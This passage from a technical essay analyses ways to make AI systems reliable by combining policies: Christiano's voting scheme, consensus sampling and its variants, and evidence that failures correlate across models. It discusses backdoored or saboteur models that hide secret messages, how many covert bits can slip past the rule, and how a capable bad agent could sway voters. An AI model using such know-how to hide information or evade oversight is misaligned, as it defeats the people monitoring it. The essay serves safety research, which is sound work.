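| Max-divergence of 1 nat | 2.7 in a billion | 2,500 |

These expected numbers are valid even if failures are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. However, they are valid only if the limits and the reference's rate hold for the messages people actually send, including messages from attackers and replies to the policy's earlier answers.

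The probability of a bad year depends on how failures are related. If they are independent, the actual number for the last row will almost certainly be within a few hundred of the expected 2,500. If one failure in training accounts for all the risk, there is a 2.7-in-a-billion chance that every answer in the year is harmful, and otherwise none is. If failures come from shared triggers, such as a new way of phrasing a request that spreads online, most years might have very few failures and one year a great many.

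Suppose the developer wants a 99% chance of a year without any harmful answer. With a bound on single messages, the rate of harmful answers per message must be at most 0.01 divided by 940 billion, or about one in 94 trillion. This requirement comes from adding the risks, which takes no assumption about dependence between messages, and assuming independence hardly changes it. With a bound on whole policies, training only has to produce a benign policy with probability 99%, provided the developer keeps the same model all year and a benign policy never causes serious harm.

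Both figures are hard to confirm by testing. By the 3/n rule, confirming the rate per message would take about 280 trillion clean trials, or 300 years of the service's own traffic. Confirming the 99% would take 300 separate training runs without a bad policy, and a judge able to certify that each policy is benign on every input.

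## Reducing the distance by combining several policies

A developer who can't confirm a tiny failure rate by testing could combine several less reliable policies, in the hope that they won't all fail together. Christiano proposed that several agents vote on one another's suggestions. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule that compares only the probabilities several models give to an output. If three policies fail independently, either method can reduce a distance of 1% to about 0.03%, and some versions can reduce it further. If the policies tend to fail together, the gain can be much smaller.

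### Christiano's vote

Christiano's procedure for reliability amplification starts from a distribution over policies that is ε-close to benign. For a single decision it works as follows:

1. Draw three agents independently from the distribution.
2. Let them talk for a while, then have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

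Suppose ε is 1%. Two or more of the agents are bad with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, and a cautious analyst assumes that such a group always does harm. Exactly one is bad with probability 3 × 0.01 × 0.99² ≈ 0.029. Let c be the probability that the group then adopts the bad agent's proposal. The new distance from benign is at most about

0.029c + 0.0003.

If the benign agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group in effect picks at random, so c is 1/3 and the distance is still 1%. If the agents do any better than chance, the distance is lower.

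Building a stronger agent raises the failure rate, about tenfold in Christiano's example of ten decisions, and the vote has to make up for that increase.

| Probability c that one bad agent prevails | Distance after the vote | Distance after a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| 0.024 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

One vote therefore more than offsets the tenfold rise only if c is below about 0.024, so two benign agents must overrule a bad one more than 97% of the time. A higher c can still work if groups vote as well. With c at 0.1, one vote leaves a distance of 0.32%, and a second vote among three such groups reduces this to just under 0.1%. This takes nine agents instead of three and assumes that c is the same for groups as for single agents.

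Votes also cost ability, because the agents spend time arguing that they could have spent on the task. Suppose a vote divides the failure probability by r and costs an amount a of ability, while building a stronger agent multiplies the failure probability by r′ and adds a′ of ability. Christiano's condition for overall progress is

a′/log r′ > a/log r.

The logarithms give the number of votes needed to undo one building step. With r′ = 10 and r a little above 3, that number is about two, so one building step must add more ability than two votes take away. Christiano considered the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". It is easiest to meet when c is close to zero, because the vote then reduces ε to about 3ε². If ε starts at one in a million, the vote reduces it to about three in a trillion, and a tenfold rise from a building step hardly matters.

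Some versions of Christiano's plan may not need the vote. If an overseer rewards a reinforcement learner and fails 1% of the time, the average reward changes by only 0.01, so the learner should still avoid actions that the overseer strongly dislikes. Christiano added that this works only if training finds nearly the best policy for that reward.

### What the vote requires

The figure of 0.0003 assumes that the three draws are independent. If the danger comes from training, each draw has to be a separate training run. Three copies of one finished model count as a single draw, because if one is a saboteur, all three are. Voting among copies can still help against random lapses in sampling. Even with separate runs, if a tenth of all failures come from a flaw that affects every run at once, no vote can bring the distance below 0.001.

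The agents must also be able to agree when many answers are right. Engineers make ordinary computations reliable by running them three times and taking the majority result, which works because only one result is correct. Christiano described a case with 99 good answers and one bad one, in which each agent picks one of the 100 at random. At least two of three agents then pick the same answer only about 3% of the time, and in 1% of those cases the shared answer is the bad one. Unless the agents can recognise one another's good answers, they can't tell the bad answer from the rest, so no procedure can reduce the chance of choosing it below 1%.

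The combined policies must be roughly equal in ability. If the distribution yields a friendly human 99% of the time and a malicious superintelligence 1% of the time, two humans are unlikely to win an argument with the superintelligence. Even if they always reject its proposal, its vote can decide between theirs, and it can favour the one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Agents of equal ability can counteract this by choosing the better proposal themselves. A small ε gives no protection against a difference in ability, since it only limits how often a bad policy is drawn.

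Agents that make a sequence of decisions together need a shared plan. Suppose three pharmacists each work out how to wean a patient off a drug over 20 visits, and the group adopts one pharmacist's first dose. If only she knows how her plan continues, the group depends on her for the other 19 visits, and the risk is again the same as with a single agent. Christiano's solution was for the agents to develop a joint plan that any of them could continue. It would also be enough for each pair to share a plan, if the third agent could settle any later dispute between them.

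### Consensus sampling

Agents can't vote against harm they can't detect. A model can hide a message in an image so well that nobody can find it by examining the image, and a security flaw in a long program can be just as hard to find. Kalai and colleagues instead use the fact that a model that hides a message usually gives its own image a much higher probability than other models do.

Their rule, consensus sampling, combines k models without knowing which of them are safe. The user chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

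1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the system abstains. The table shows one round with s = 2 for three pharmacists' models, of which only model 3 is unsafe.

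| Package | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of all three | Average of the lowest two | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug | 80% | 70% | 10% | 53.3% | 40% | 75% |
| Branded drug | 19.9% | 30% | 0% | 16.6% | 9.95% | 60% |
| Lethal dose | 0.1% | 0% | 90% | 30.0% | 0.05% | 0.17% |

Choosing a model at random and using its output would kill 30% of customers. One round of consensus sampling returns a lethal dose with probability 0.05%.

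The proof of the risk bound follows these columns. In a given round, the system draws y with the average of all k probabilities and accepts it with the ratio in step 3. Multiplying the two leaves the average of the s lowest probabilities for y. That is no more than the average over any fixed group of s models, including the safest s. Adding up over all harmful outputs shows that one round does harm with probability at most the average risk of the safest s models. There are at most R rounds, so

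P(unsafe event) ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models).

This holds for every unsafe event at once, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

Let Z be the probability that a round returns an answer, which is the sum of the "lowest two" column in the example. With R rounds, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Its answers follow the same distribution whichever round produces them, so extra rounds cannot raise the risk above 1/Z times the average risk of the safest models.

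In the example, Z is 0.5. With ten rounds, the system abstains once in 1,024 times, and its risk is at most twice the average risk of the safest two models. The system returns a lethal dose 0.1% of the time. If Z is 0.001, the system abstains 99% of the time with ten rounds. Reducing abstention to 1% takes about 4,600 rounds, which raises the limit on the risk to 990 times the average.

Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent procedure in which the system draws R outputs from the safe models alone, and the unsafe models affect only which of these it returns or whether it abstains. The factor of R therefore has the same origin as the factor of n in best-of-n sampling. Since there are R + 1 possible results, an unsafe model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per answer, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10.

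A smaller s makes the outputs safer but increases abstention. With s = 1, a single safe model is enough for the risk bound, but an unsafe model can make the system abstain by giving every ordinary output probability zero. Guaranteeing that the system usually answers requires a majority of safe models whose distributions overlap. If two of three models are safe and their overlap (1 minus their total variation distance) is 0.2, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ after R rounds, or 35% after ten. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve the worst-case risk factor without abstaining more often.

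### The two-model construction

Consensus sampling extends the method that Vyas and colleagues developed for near access-freeness. Their system trains two models on separate halves of the data, takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, and rescales the results. Consensus sampling with k = 2 and s = 1 gives exactly this distribution whenever it answers. This also works for a protected work that appears in up to m training items if the developer trains m + 1 models on separate parts of the data and takes the smallest probability, because at least one of those models was trained without the work.

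Vyas and colleagues' system always answers, even when the two models hardly overlap. Aloni Cohen used this to construct a counterexample in which the system returns a protected work every time. Consensus sampling with ten rounds would almost always abstain in that case. The threats also differ, since Vyas and colleagues want to stop a model from accidentally reproducing its training data, while Kalai and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the unsafe models.

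In a test on small images, Vyas and colleagues added enough copies of two "protected" pictures to make up about 2% of the training data. A model trained on all the data reproduced both. They then applied their log-ratio filter with a limit of 500 bits, which rejected 3.5% of outputs, and found no copies among 2,000 of the remaining images. A limit of 500 bits would be useless against most harms, but it can prevent exact copying here because, by their estimate, a model that had never seen a given picture would produce it exactly with a probability of around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

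### When safe models rarely overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open image model. For each of 30 prompts, two sources generated images normally and a third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. A decoder could read the number in every image from the third source. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, though with only 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

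Kalai and colleagues call the test a sanity check, and it was easy in two ways. The two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third source gave its own picture probability 1 and everything else probability 0. Z is therefore about one half for every prompt, and the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which roughly match the observed rates. Kalai and colleagues also ran a simulation with 64-bit strings and a hidden message of 1 to 16 bits. The rule suppressed long messages much more than short ones. A one-bit message can't be suppressed, because a safe source gives the right bit half the time by chance.

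Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long answers, even when all are harmless. If one model tends to use dashes and another tends to use commas, each new sentence makes the text less typical of one of them. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and note that the overlap can shrink exponentially with answer length.

A developer can avoid most of the abstention by combining the models one token at a time, as Vyas and colleagues did with two language models of 350 million parameters. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either one. Its max-divergence from the two averaged 0.23 bits per token, compared with 3.2 bits of ordinary unpredictability. Over 200 tokens, the divergence adds up to about 46 bits, which still rules out accidental copying of the whole passage because that needs about 645 bits. But it would give no protection against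 an unsafe event that the safe models produce once in a million answers, since that rate leaves a margin of only 20 bits.

Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to increase overlap:

- Use the rule for short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas, where good models often agree.
- Let a small trusted model write the answer, with large models only giving hints beforehand or checking validity afterwards.
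- Train large models to stay close to the small one.
- Multiply every acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 1, and accept that the limit on the risk also rises by a factor of 2ᴸ.

For example, with Z = 0.001 and L = 8, ten rounds could end in abstention as little as 5% of the time instead of 99%. The system could then do harm up to 2,560 times as often as the safest models do on average, which may be acceptable if their risk is one in a billion.

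Even with overlap, the combination produces harmful outputs on a prompt if all the models do. The bound also covers only one prompt at a time, so at 3.5 bits per answer, an unsafe model might pass on a 67-bit card number in about 20 answers.

### Replacing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but records every rejected output. If all rounds fail, it takes up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these outputs, it sums the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the output with the largest sum.

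The paper proves a risk bound of

R × (average risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that this last step returns something harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible because Z is positive and R can grow. But with Z at 0.001 and ten rounds, the second term is 0.99ρ, and the proof doesn't limit ρ. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the original rule would have abstained. With a single round, the last step has only one rejected output to return, so the whole procedure is the same as picking a model at random. In the pharmacy example, it gives a lethal dose 30% of the time.

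The experiments compare both methods using simulated unsafe models, which the researchers made by altering the probabilities of real models. The "safe rate" is the share of all runs that return a response from a safe model. The table also gives the share that return a response from an unsafe model, calculated by subtracting the shares of safe responses and abstentions from 100%.

| Setting | Original: safe | Original: unsafe | Original: abstained | Variant: safe | Variant: unsafe |
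|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority of models unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper describes the higher safe rate as a fivefold improvement in safety. The variant is much more useful, and a larger share of its answers come from safe models. But it also returned responses from unsafe models about twice as often in two of the three settings, so someone who regards abstention as harmless would prefer the original. These rates don't measure harm directly, since an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

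The paper adds a feedback step. When someone later finds that a response was unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that response the highest probability and stops using it on similar tasks. The step correctly identified unsafe models about 90% of the time in the simulations. But it needs a judge who can recognise harm, and consensus sampling was designed to work without one.

### Judging proposals or comparing probabilities

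Consensus sampling can be used for Christiano's problem. Suppose we draw three policies from a distribution that is 0.01-close to benign, and set s = 2. With probability 0.9997, at least two are benign, and then the combination does no serious harm because a benign policy never does. The probability of serious harm is therefore at most 0.0003, the same bound Christiano's vote would give if c were zero. With s = 1, harm requires all three policies to be bad, a one-in-a-million event, but a single bad policy can block every answer, and at least one of the three is bad about 3% of the time.

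This works because R times zero is zero. If each policy instead errs on 1% of prescriptions, consensus sampling offers no improvement. Three identical models that each give a lethal dose 1% of the time overlap perfectly, so the rule accepts every output and gives lethal doses at the same rate. Agents that recognise a lethal dose could vote against it.

Christiano's case of 99 good answers shows the same difference. If each policy always gives one particular answer, chosen at random in training, three policies will usually give three different answers, so consensus sampling abstains. Agents able to judge the answers could pick a good one, or a brilliant proposal that only one of them would have thought of, whereas consensus sampling almost never returns an output that has high probability under only one model.

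On the other hand, a clever agent can persuade voters, but no argument changes the probabilities that the other models give to an output. The probabilities can also expose hidden messages that voters would approve. The rule comes with a proof, while c has to be measured with bad agents that may be less capable than the real ones. Consensus sampling seems better suited to sabotage that is hard to detect in short or standardised outputs, while voting seems better suited to visible mistakes in open-ended work.

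### How independent are the failures?

Both methods assume that a majority of the policies won't fail at once. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s, when some hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's experiment, which showed that separately written versions can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who also found substantial common failures among 48 programs written by AI coding agents. It also describes a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs achieved less than half the gain in reliability that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

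Language models often share mistakes on test questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others.

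In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models on ten groups of benchmarks and corrected for tempting options. They measured how different two models were by how little a compression program gained from compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together, after adjusting for the mix of characters. On a scale where 0 means no more shared errors than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore help, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. They did not test whether groups of dissimilar models vote better.

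A majority vote can even do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote also included weaker models, which would have lowered its score even if their errors had been independent.

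The correlation varies by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 in whether five models solved the same calculation problems, and cited this as a reason to combine models.

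For rare failures, even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit. If two agents each fail with probability ε and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

ε² + ρε(1 − ε).

With ε at 1% and ρ at 0.38, two given agents are both bad 0.39% of the time, about 39 times as often as if they were independent. A group of three then has a bad majority at least 0.39% of the time, so a vote can't make up for a tenfold rise in failures even if c is zero. The same is true for any correlation above about 0.09 between each pair.

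These correlations come from mistakes on difficult questions, where the question itself misleads many models, so they may not apply to the failures that Christiano had in mind. If a rare accident in one training run gives a model a hidden aim, the same accident may well not happen in another run. But runs that share data and methods may also share the cause, and nobody can estimate that correlation without observing such accidents. An attacker can also create a correlation. Kalai and colleagues expect their rule to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in several models, while some jailbreaks work on many models at once.

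A developer who uses consensus sampling also has to balance independence against overlap. Models from different companies with different training data are less likely to share a hidden flaw, but they are less likely to assign similar probabilities to the same answer, so the system abstains more often. Retraining one model with a new random seed should give more overlap, but any flaw in the data will be present in every copy.
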